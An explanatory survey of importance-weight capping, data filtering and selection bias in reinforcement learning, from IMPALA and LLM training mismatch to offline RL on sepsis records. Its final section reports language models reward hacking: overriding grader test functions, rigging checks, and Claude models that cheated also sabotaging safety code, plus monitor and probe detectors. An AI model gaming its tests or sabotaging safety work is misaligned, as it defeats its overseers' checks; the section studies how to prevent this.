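The condition also assumes that the agent decides independently in each state whether to follow the target. Suppose $a$ earns 1 in each of two successive states, and in every episode an operator overrides the agent in exactly one of them, forcing $b$, which earns 0. Across episodes, the agent takes $a$ in each state, so coverage seems adequate when each state is checked separately. But no episode contains $a$ twice, so no weight can recover the return of 2 that such an episode would earn.

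### What a cap on the weights does

Engineers usually cap very large weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias in a predictable direction.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, worked it out for a system in which many actors collect experience while a central learner updates the policy. By the time a trajectory reaches the learner, the policy may be several updates ahead of the one that produced it. Their correction, V-trace, limits each step's ratio to a maximum $\bar\rho$. They show that a learner with a table of values then converges to the correct values of a *different* policy,

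$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a|s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a|s),\ \pi(a|s)\big)}{\sum_{x}\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(x|s),\ \pi(x|s)\big)}$$

Suppose the behaviour policy takes two actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the target with probabilities (0.1, 0.9). With a cap of 1, the minimum is 0.1 for both actions, so the learner evaluates a policy that chooses at random. If the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, the results for different caps are:

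| Cap $\bar\rho$ | Policy evaluated | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| 4 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| 9 or more | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.90 |

The cap pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value, so it understates how much better or worse the learner's policy is. When the learner is only a few updates ahead, as in IMPALA, the two policies are similar and the bias should be small.

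This cap depends only on the state and the action, so it doesn't distort the probabilities of what follows each action. The bias comes entirely from changing which policy the learner evaluates. V-trace also caps the ratios used to pass later prediction errors back to earlier states, but this second cap affects only how fast the learner converges.

Another option is to choose the behaviour policy so that large weights rarely arise. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) proposes taking each action roughly in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the typical size of the return that follows. Suppose the target policy takes one action 10% of the time for a return of 9, and another 90% of the time for a return of 1. The behaviour policy then takes each action half the time, with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, so every weighted return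 is $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8 \times 1 = 1.8$, exactly the target policy's average return. Data from the target policy itself would be noisier. This method deliberately oversamples actions with large returns, but the weights correct the bias because they are known and finite.

### Adding a model, or resampling

A *doubly robust* estimator combines importance weights with a model's prediction of the reward. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the one-step version as

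$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\big[r - \hat R(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ its average under the target policy. Jiang and Li extended the idea to longer trajectories in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The weight now multiplies only the model's error, so a good model leaves it little to amplify. And if the weights are exact, the estimate is right on average even with a bad model.

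In the two-action example, suppose the model correctly predicts a reward of 0 for the first action but predicts 0.8 for the second, which actually earns 1. The model alone gives an estimate of 0.72 for the target policy's value. Plain importance sampling gives 9 for each record of the second action and 0 for the rest, while the doubly robust version gives 2.52 and 0.72 respectively. Both methods average 0.9, the true value, but the doubly robust version reduces the standard deviation from 2.7 to 0.54.

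Using a model also reduces the error that capping introduces. If we cap the weights at 2 without normalising them, the plain estimate drops to 0.2, while the doubly robust one drops only to 0.76. But if the data contain no examples of an action, we can't use them to correct the model's estimate for that action, so we rely on the model alone.

With resampling, the learner instead draws old experience with probability proportional to its weight, then treats the draws as if they were fresh. A transition with a weight of 9 turns up nine times as often as one with a weight of 1, instead of causing one update nine times the size. Like prioritised replay, this avoids very large updates to a neural network. But resampling adds no information, so if only ten of 10,000 trajectories match the target policy, the learner gets copies of those ten.

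### Capping tokens in language-model training

Language-model training needs these corrections even when engineers intend to train only on fresh responses. One program, the inference engine, generates the responses quickly, and another, the training engine, computes the updates. Both load the same weights but round and add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes a second source of mismatch, *staleness*, which arises when engineers use one batch of responses for several updates, as they did for DeepSeek-R1.

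*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the gap between engines is small on average but very large for a few tokens. The gap is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a rounding error can change which ones are used. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other.

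Many teams cap each token's ratio at a fixed number or drop tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about. Suppose the training engine's odds are five times the inference engine's for each of two tokens. If the training engine gives the first token a probability of 0.1, its ratio is 4.6. If it gives the second a probability of 0.99, the ratio is only 1.04, because both engines' probabilities are close to 1. A cap of 2 more than halves the first token's weight and leaves the second's unchanged.

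Their alternative, CIS, limits the disagreement in odds, which amounts to a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$. With $\lambda = 2.3$, the value they used, the cap is 3.07 for the first token and 1.02 for the second. They trained a small mixture-of-experts model on school maths problems, three times for each method, and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 28.9%.

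| Treatment of the ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 31.0% |
| Used exactly | 32.5% |
| Capped at 2 | 31.4% |
| Capped at 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Tokens outside a fixed range dropped (IcePop) | 34.2% |
| Capped more tightly for confident tokens (CIS) | 34.8% |
| As in CIS, with very small weights also raised | 6.0% |

The cap of 1.13 affected about 4% of tokens, roughly the same share as CIS, yet it ruined the model. Which tokens a cap affects therefore matters far more than how many. Raising small weights was just as damaging, probably because it gave substantial credit to text to which the training engine assigned very low probability. CIS beat IcePop only slightly, and on two other models all the methods were within a few points of each other.

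No such correction guarantees stable training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that capping and masking sometimes only delayed a collapse.

### Dropping whole responses

*Trust Region Masking* argues for dropping the whole response if any token's mismatch exceeds a limit. One badly mismatched token changes the context for every later token, so ignoring only that token doesn't make the rest a fair sample. PPO's standard clipping doesn't solve this either, because it leaves the update uncapped when a token's ratio is high and its advantage is negative. In tests on maths problems, clipping made training less stable, while dropping mismatched responses kept it stable.

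The drawback is the bias against length mentioned earlier. If each token independently has a probability $p$ of breaking the limit, a response of $T$ tokens survives with probability

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$, about 90% of 1,000-token responses survive, 37% of 10,000-token responses and 5% of 30,000-token responses. The model therefore learns less from long responses, both correct and incorrect, and problems that need long reasoning have less influence on training. If breaking the limit is unrelated to correctness, the filter doesn't make long responses look better or worse than they are.

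The length-neutral remedy replaces the worst token with an average over the response. The simplest version keeps a response if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\rho_t - 1| \le \delta$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's ratio and $\delta$ is between 0.03 and 0.10. A more elaborate version gives early tokens more weight, because more text depends on them. Averaging has the opposite weakness, since a long response can hide a bad token. A single ratio of 50 adds 0.098 to the score of a 500-token response but only 0.005 to that of a 10,000-token one. In the experiments, a loose limit on the worst token failed, and so did a loose limit on the average, but the two together worked.

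The proof that the method's training improves the policy assumes that every context the model could reach is within the limit, so the filter has nothing to remove. Once the filter starts removing responses, the guarantee no longer applies. A low rejection rate gives only limited reassurance, because the few rejected responses can account for most of the importance weight. The paper suggests monitoring the share of accepted responses as a warning sign and keeping it above 70%.

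Some filters also take the reward into account. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes dropping responses that the policy has drifted too far from, but only if their advantage is negative. The stated reason is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek's engineers found that this stabilised some training runs.

This filter depends directly on outcomes. As shown earlier, a dropped response counts as if it had earned the baseline. Suppose the policy has drifted away from a kind of answer that is right 30% of the time, and the baseline is 0.5. Without a filter, training discourages such answers. If the filter drops all of them, it has no effect on them either way. If it drops only the wrong ones, they count on average as $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, so training *reinforces* a below-average kind of answer. (This ignores the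 importance weights, which would shrink the effect.)

In *CARM* (2026), dropping all mismatched responses gave scores of 75.6% on three years of AIME problems and 50.6% on a coding benchmark. Dropping only those with negative advantages gave 60.3% and 42.2%. These results fit the calculation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and it used a different model and a different measure of drift from DeepSeek's.

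### Dropping stale responses

A filter based purely on age can remove long responses disproportionately, even though a response's age has no obvious connection with its quality. In *asynchronous* training, the model keeps writing while the policy updates, so long responses go through more updates before they are finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the age a response acquires while the model is writing it from the age it acquires while waiting in a pool of finished responses. When the pool gets too full, the paper's method, PACE, rejects the surplus. Its simplest version rejects the oldest responses first.

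They found signs that the age filter removes hard problems. In a test with a fixed policy, prompts that the model answered less accurately tended to have older responses. Late in training, the age filter also produced a higher training reward than synchronous training, which waits for every response and has no staleness. A filter can raise the average training reward without improving the model. If half the prompts have a 90% success rate and half have 30%, the average reward is 60%. Rejecting half of the responses to the hard prompts raises it to 70%.

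Li and colleagues call this a potential selection bias and say that the higher reward "may partly reflect a shift toward easier training data". Their accuracy results on separate test problems are mixed. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks, each taken at the checkpoint with the best average.

| Training method | Text only | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
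| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, filtered by age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, filtered by adjusted age | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Filtering by age worked much better than not filtering, despite the apparent bias. In the text-only task it still did worse than synchronous training, as one would expect if its higher training reward came partly from easier prompts. With the code tool it did slightly better than synchronous training.

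The adjusted filter keeps the full penalty for time spent waiting but reduces the penalty for time spent writing if the updated policy would still assign similar probabilities to the text written so far. It can then keep long responses to hard problems. The adjustment improved accuracy by about two points in both tasks, and a training step still took 28 seconds, compared with 97 for synchronous training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping hard problems, because the adjusted score also identifies out-of-date responses more accurately.

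## Offline learning from data that has already been selected

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a learner trains only on a fixed dataset and doesn't act until training is over. This suits tasks where experiments would be dangerous or expensive, such as treating hospital patients. But people or circumstances have usually selected the data already, and unlike most learners that reuse old experience, an offline learner can't collect what is missing.

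A learner that acts during training soon discovers most of its overestimates by acting on them, but an offline learner acts on them only after training, when it can no longer learn from the results.

### Three routes and the missing crashes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a footpath, along a busy road or across a railway line. The footpath always returns 5. The road returns 8 in 70% of runs and −20 in the other 30%, when a car hits the robot. The railway line always returns −20. The dataset contains 100 runs on each route, and an engineer deletes the runs that ended in a crash.

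| Route | True value | Runs left | Average of the runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Road | −0.4 | 70 | 8 |
| Railway line | −20 | 0 | none |

The road now looks best. The railway line has no data, so its estimate depends on how the software handles gaps. A table that starts every estimate at 0 would rank the railway last. But if rewards were delivery times with a minus sign, the railway would rank first, because every real return would be below 0. A neural network would generalise from other routes, and its estimate for the railway could be 9.

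Q-learning's max term makes such guesses more dangerous because it selects overestimates and passes them back to earlier states. If the robot could act during training, it would cross the railway line once, record −20 and lower the estimate, but when it learns offline, the error remains no matter how long it trains.

Holding back part of the dataset for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the test runs are missing the crashes too. Off-policy evaluation would give a score of 8 to a policy that always takes the road.

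### What pessimism can and can't repair

The main reply is *pessimism*, which means marking an action down if the data contain few examples of it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analysed a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty $b(s,a)$ at every update:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

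The hats mark quantities estimated from the dataset. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples, $n(s,a)$, grows. Other methods rule out rare actions or keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.

With a simplified penalty of $10/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples of an action, the footpath's estimated value drops from 5 to 4. The railway line has no data, which counts as one example, as in Kumar and colleagues' formula. Its value drops from a guess of 9 to −1, so the robot avoids it. But the road drops only from 8 to 6.8, and the robot still takes it. The robot would switch to the footpath only if six or fewer road runs had remained in the data. With ten times as much data, the road's penalty falls to 0.4, so the learner becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

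Pessimism accounts for chance errors in a fair sample but not for outcomes that somebody removed, and the proofs behind it assume that nobody removed any. Deleting crashes can even shrink the penalty, because one of the main terms in Kumar and colleagues' version is proportional to how much the value of the next state varies in the data, and crashes are a large part of that variation.

A count of the deleted runs would help. If the engineer notes that 30 of the 100 road runs are missing, and no run can return less than −20, then the average over all 100 is at least

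$$\frac{70 \times 8 + 30 \times (-20)}{100} = -0.4$$

A learner that used this worst case would take the footpath. It would be too cautious if the runs had gone missing for harmless reasons, but using the worst case doesn't require knowing why they went missing.

### Copying experts or learning from failures

An engineer with a fixed dataset can also skip value estimates and imitate the recorded behaviour, perhaps keeping only the runs with the highest returns. Kumar and colleagues compared imitation with pessimistic offline learning. They describe the data by a *coverage* constant $C^*$, the smallest number for which

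$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^*$$

in every state and for every action. Here $d^*$ is how often the best policy would visit that state and take that action, and $\mu$ is how often the dataset contains the pair. If the best policy produced the data, $C^*$ is 1. If the data rarely contain something the best policy does often, $C^*$ is large.

For tasks whose total return is at most 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

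$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline learning: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ the size of the dataset and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of the task. More data shrink both terms for offline learning, but for imitation they shrink only the second. Keeping the top tenth of runs can bring $C^*$ closer to 1, which reduces imitation's first term, but it makes the second ten times as large. It also lowers $C^*$ only if high returns reflect good decisions and not luck.

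Kumar and colleagues tested the two approaches on simulated robot-arm tasks that end in success or failure. The expert data came from a scripted controller. The noisy data came from a less reliable version of the script and included failed attempts. The table gives success rates:

| Task | Imitation, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
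| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The datasets were the same size, so the noisy ones contained fewer good demonstrations, yet they gave far better results. The noisy data show which mistakes end badly and how to recover from the others, which perfect runs can't show. The experiment doesn't separate the value of the failures from the value of the wider range of situations they cover. The expert data also didn't come from filtering the noisy data, though a perfect filter for success would be meant to produce a similar dataset.

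Offline learning needed careful tuning to do this well. Without that tuning, its success rates on expert data were 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3%, about the same as imitation's or worse. In a large maze, imitation succeeded 4.8% of the time and offline learning never did, even after tuning.

The 2026 maths experiment with language models described earlier also gave mixed results, but those models kept generating new answers, which an offline learner can't do.

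### A few good runs among many bad ones

Filtering can be worthwhile for pessimistic methods because they stay close to the recorded behaviour, including its mistakes. If 95 runs out of 100 are bad, the bad ones can limit how well the learned policy performs.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, studied this on 62 datasets for simulated robots. They made 32 of them by mixing a small or moderate share of good runs into runs by a random policy. They compared training on all the runs, training on only the 10% with the highest returns, and sampling each run with probability proportional to $e^{G/\alpha}$, where $G$ is its return rescaled to between 0 and 1. A variant of this weighting subtracts the return expected from the run's starting state, so that runs aren't favored just for starting in a good state.

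HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, shows the differences clearly because all its episodes have the same length. The scores below are for imitation, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert:

| Share of expert data | All runs | Top 10% of runs | Weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
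| 100% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The filter works well when its cut-off matches the share of good runs. When experts supply only 5% of the data, about half of the top tenth that the filter keeps is random behaviour. When they supply 50%, the filter discards four fifths of the expert runs, and the score drops to half of that from training on all the data. In the last row every run is good, so filtering only reduces the amount of data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.70.

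Weighting is close to a filter whose cut-off adjusts to the data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used for two of the offline learners, the best run counts about 22,000 times as much as the worst. If only a few runs are good, they get most of the weight, and if many are good, they share it. For imitation, weighting beat training on everything on 58 of the 62 datasets, while the top-10% filter did so on 39. Weighting also helped three offline learning algorithms, which reached roughly the level they achieved on pure expert data when only 5% to 10% of the runs were good. It made little difference to them on 30 ordinary datasets, which already contained plenty of good runs.

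Luck limits all of these approaches, because selecting by return can favour a gamble that happened to pay off, as shown earlier. The theory behind Hong and colleagues' weights therefore requires a deterministic environment. Weighting still helped on three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time. But this is a mild test, because the noise affects every action alike and doesn't create a gamble that looks good only when it pays off.

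They also found that raising a dataset's average return improved offline learning only up to a point, after which performance fell. They suggest that the datasets with the highest average returns covered too few situations. Filtering by return is therefore most useful when results depend mainly on the agent's decisions, good runs are scarce, and enough of them remain to cover the situations the agent will face.

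### Patients who leave the record

Much of the selection in medical records happens before any engineer sees the data. Many studies focus on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers train policies on intensive-care records to recommend doses of both treatments.

Patients leave these records for reasons related to their health, a pattern statisticians call *informative dropout*. Wang and colleagues found that about 72% of sepsis patients had incomplete records for the 48 hours after onset, nearly all because they left intensive care early. Doctors discharge patients who are doing well, so the later hours over-represent people who are still ill. Deaths have the opposite effect because they remove the sickest patients, which makes the remaining group look healthier.

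To measure the bias, Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete records and cut some short. They were more likely to cut the records of patients with good signs, especially those who would be alert at the next measurement. They then estimated the value of the doctors' policy and of three learned policies, with higher values meaning healthier patients. The last column shows the estimates with the keep-probability weights described earlier.

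| Policy | Complete records | Shortened records | Shortened records, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN (a variant of DQN) | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ (avoids rare actions) | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Without weighting, the estimates for all the policies were too low by similar amounts, so their ranking didn't change. A treatment that gets patients out of intensive care sooner than others would have more of its good results missing from the data, and could drop in the ranking. On the real records, weighting raised the estimates by only about 1% to 2%. Nobody knows the true dropout rule for those records, so the correction could be small because the bias is small or because the model of dropout is wrong.

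### Random dropout and survival times

Dropout can distort a study's results even when it is unrelated to health. Suppose one treatment always gives patients six months to live. Another gives half of them two months and the other half twelve, for an average of seven. Each month, a random 10% of the patients still in the study move away. Patients who live longer have more time to move, so the study records the deaths of 81% of the two-month patients but only 28% of the twelve-month patients. If the analyst deletes everyone who moved away, the second treatment's average falls to 4.6 months, and the first looks better.

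Goldberg and Kosorok (2012), in *Q-learning with censored data*, corrected for this in a version of Q-learning whose rewards are survival times. (An observation is *censored* if the patient leaves before the outcome is known.) Their method works backwards from the last treatment decision, and in fitting the Q-values it gives each stage $t$ of a patient's treatment the weight

$$\frac{\delta_t}{\hat S_C(R_1 + \dots + R_t)}$$

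Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the patient was still in the study when the stage ended and 0 otherwise. The sum is the time from the start of treatment to the end of that stage, and $\hat S_C$ is the estimated chance of remaining in the study that long. In the example, each recorded survival of two months counts 1.2 times and each of twelve months counts 3.5 times, which brings the average back to seven months.

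Goldberg and Kosorok tested the method on a simulated three-year cancer trial with a choice of harsher or milder treatment at up to three points. The learned policies gave an average survival of just over 17 months, compared with 17.85 for the best possible policy, and beat every fixed sequence of treatments. Deleting the patients who dropped out made the learned policies moderately worse when up to 30% dropped out at times spread evenly over the trial, and substantially worse when half dropped out in a pattern that left few long survival times on record.

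The method assumes that dropout is unrelated to a patient's characteristics or survival. That may be reasonable for patients who move away, but not for those who leave because they are getting worse. Wang and colleagues' method allows the second kind of dropout, but it needs a shadow variable. For the sepsis records, they used the patient's previous consciousness score.

### Who gets into the study

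Researchers remove more patients when they decide whom to include. *Organ-Agents* (2025), which built a simulator of patients' physiology, started with 180,733 patients. Rules about age, length of stay and complete data left 38,288, of whom 7,134 entered the sepsis group. In the comparison group without sepsis, missing heights alone removed 9,628 patients, more than the 7,895 who remained. If staff skip measuring height in an emergency, excluding patients with missing heights removes the most urgent cases.

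Rules about length of stay depend on outcomes more directly, since a stay can be short because the patient recovered quickly or died quickly. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) shows that the choice of time-step size can introduce such a rule. Most sepsis studies divide each stay into four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and had to exclude stays shorter than a single step, so changing the step size also changed which patients were included. To make the comparison fair, they used only patients who qualified under all four settings. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall.

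How a study defines death also affects which cases count as successes. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a death only if it came within 48 hours of the patient's last observation, for a death rate of 9.2% among 19,418 patients. The AI Clinician, an influential earlier system for recommending sepsis treatment, learned from survival at 90 days, and the death rate in its data was 22.5%. The two studies select patients by much the same criteria, so most of the gap probably comes from the cut-off. A patient who dies a week after the last observation counts as a success in the 2025 study and a failure in the AI Clinician's data.

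Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend the AI Clinician against its critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and describe further exclusions. They left out all hospitals whose data looked unreliable, such as those that didn't record drug infusion rates. This rule doesn't depend on how individual patients fared, so it is less likely to distort the comparison between treatments, although the results may not apply to the excluded hospitals.

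The critics tested their own model on 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues objected that deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine, and this dataset has no examples of patients who went without one. Requiring both treatments also selects patients by outcome. A patient who recovers on fluids alone never needs vasopressors and is left out of the data, so fluids look less effective than they are.

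### Treatments that look bad because the sickest patients get them

The critics also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues reply that importance sampling gives zero weight to every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest.

In the earlier examples, deleting data by giving it zero weight caused no bias, because the recorded state included everything that influenced the choice of action. Doctors, however, see things that aren't in the record. If two patients have identical measurements but one looks much worse, the doctor may treat only the one who looks worse. The untreated patients are then healthier than treated patients with the same measurements, and weights based on the records can't correct for this.

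Komorowski and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician doesn't share this bias because it recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave on average. The higher doses suggest that the bias doesn't dominate, but it could still be present. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that their learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because sicker patients receive more of it.

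Pessimism doesn't solve this problem either. The AI Clinician, for example, can choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommends. This limit keeps it from recommending treatments that doctors rarely gave, but a common treatment can still look harmful because of who receives it.

### How data preparation changes the recommendations

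Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, measured how much a learned sepsis policy depends on choices researchers make before or during training. They used records of 7,956 patients and a DQN-style learner, and changed one choice at a time.

Switching from one-hour to four-hour steps made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often and fluids alone 34% less often. Leaving past treatments out of the patient's recorded state had a larger effect. The policy then recommended some vasopressor at every step, and its overall recommendations were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluids.

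Lu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the second result. Both treatments become more dangerous as they accumulate, so patients who have already had a lot tend to receive less and to do worse. If the learner's input omits past doses, it associates low current doses with bad outcomes and assigns higher value to larger doses. This bias arises even though the data include every patient, because the learner can't compare patients with similar treatment histories.

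Worryingly, the policies also gave vasopressors to the least ill patients five to seven times as often as doctors did, but rarely gave the sickest patients the high doses that doctors commonly use. Even repeating the training with a different random starting point produced noticeably different recommendations, but the resulting policies had similar estimated values, so the estimates couldn't show which policy to trust.

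## Filtering misbehaviour out of a language model's training

Language models can hack their rewards too. A coding model might rewrite the tests that grade its code instead of fixing the code. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding problems also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings (recounted in Khalifa, Khan et al., *Countdown-Code*, 2026).

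An obvious precaution is to detect the cheating and delete it before the model can learn from it. With a perfect detector, training would never directly reward a cheat, but the model could still become more inclined to cheat because filtering also changes what it learns from the remaining data.

### Leaving cheats out or counting them against the model

Engineers can screen out a flagged response, so that it plays no part in the update, or keep it and lower its reward as a penalty. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a coding problem. Two are right, four are wrong, and two are wrong but get past the tests by cheating. The advantages are then:

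| Treatment of the cheats | Right answers | Wrong answers | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward 1) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Screened out before the group average | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Reward set to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

Screening removes the reward for cheating but doesn't discourage it. Like a dropped truncated response, a cheating response that is screened out counts as if it had earned the baseline reward, which is more than an honest failure earns. A penalty that lowers the reward to that of a wrong answer or below makes cheating no better than failing honestly.

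### What happened with a perfect detector

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda, describes experiments that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding tasks with a deliberate flaw. The grader called a test function by name, and the model could define a function with the same name to replace the real one. The prompt mentioned the function but didn't point out the flaw.

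Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Under ordinary GRPO it discovered the trick after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps it cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A model trained without the flaw cheated on about 0% of them.

The team then used a perfect detector, which compared each answer with the real tests. Cheating stayed at about 0% with a penalty, but reached 0.9% with screening and was slowly rising in some runs. Both methods also produced models that programmed slightly better than those trained without the flaw. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that attempts to cheat may go along with poor reasoning even when cheating is impossible.

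The team attributes the rise under screening to related behaviour that the filter left in the data when it removed cheats. The detector flagged answers that passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data with its full reward.

A small calculation shows how this could reinforce the habit of replacing tests. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests. Answers that leave the tests alone have an average reward of 0.2. Of the answers that replace them, the 20% that are right earn 1, and screening drops the other 80%, which then count as if they had earned the baseline. While the habit is rare, the baseline is about 0.2, so these answers are worth

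$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

Training would therefore favour replacing the tests, even though it never rewards an actual cheat. As with the can-collecting robot's deleted rescues, the habit looks better because its failures are missing from the data. If the cheats had instead scored 0, both kinds of answer would be worth 0.2, and any lower score would discourage the habit. The experiment didn't test this calculation, but attempts to replace the tests did persist and grow in the screened runs.

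### With less accurate detectors

An imperfect detector leaves some cheating unflagged, and training then reinforces it like any other success. The team simulated this by randomly making some of the detector's answers wrong. They also tried two realistic detectors, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a second language model acting as a judge. Across these settings, cheating rose above 20% in four screened runs but only one penalized run.

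Screening did result in about 2.3% higher task performance than penalties at the same level of detector accuracy. If the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, screening discards one example, but a penalty makes every token of that answer less likely. Screening too much gives each missed cheat more influence on the update, as happened in one run where the detector came to flag more than half the responses.

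These comparisons use three runs per setting. Most runs either stayed nearly free of cheating or jumped to rates of 40% to 60%, so a difference of four runs to one could be partly due to luck. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later made a comparison with ten runs per setting in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe, but they found no benefit from screening when the detector is a judge.

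The workshop paper added a medical task in which the model earned partial reward for telling patients what they wanted to hear. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a flaw in the reward, with no significant increase in cheating.

### Cleaning the data before reinforcement learning

Engineers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning starts, and they can filter those examples too. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that checks that solution. It can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle or rig the check.

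Researchers collected 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed a check, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept answers (fewer than 200) were cheats. The filter removed honest failures but missed these cheats, which were designed to pass the check.

Eight smaller models went straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. The team then took models that hadn't learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on the o4-mini answers, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated at all.

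The team then removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model, and changed nothing else. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any treatment.

Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked reasonably well. They brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly. The penalties were mild, since a detected cheat still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, while an honest failure earned 0. GRPO discourages a cheat only if the group's average reward is higher than the cheat's reward, so the smallest penalty has little effect until most of the group succeeds. This may be why larger penalties worked better.

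The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. A monitor flagged 38% of the answers that passed the visible tests there as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training. Raising the penalty brought the share down to 15%.

### Why the timing of the filter matters

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, and filtering beforehand makes the model less likely to try cheating. In a replication of the o4-mini fine-tuning described below, a model cheated on 4.7% of tasks before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 54% chance of containing at least one cheat. If the rate were 0.01%, the chance would be 0.16%, and training might finish before the model was ever rewarded for cheating.

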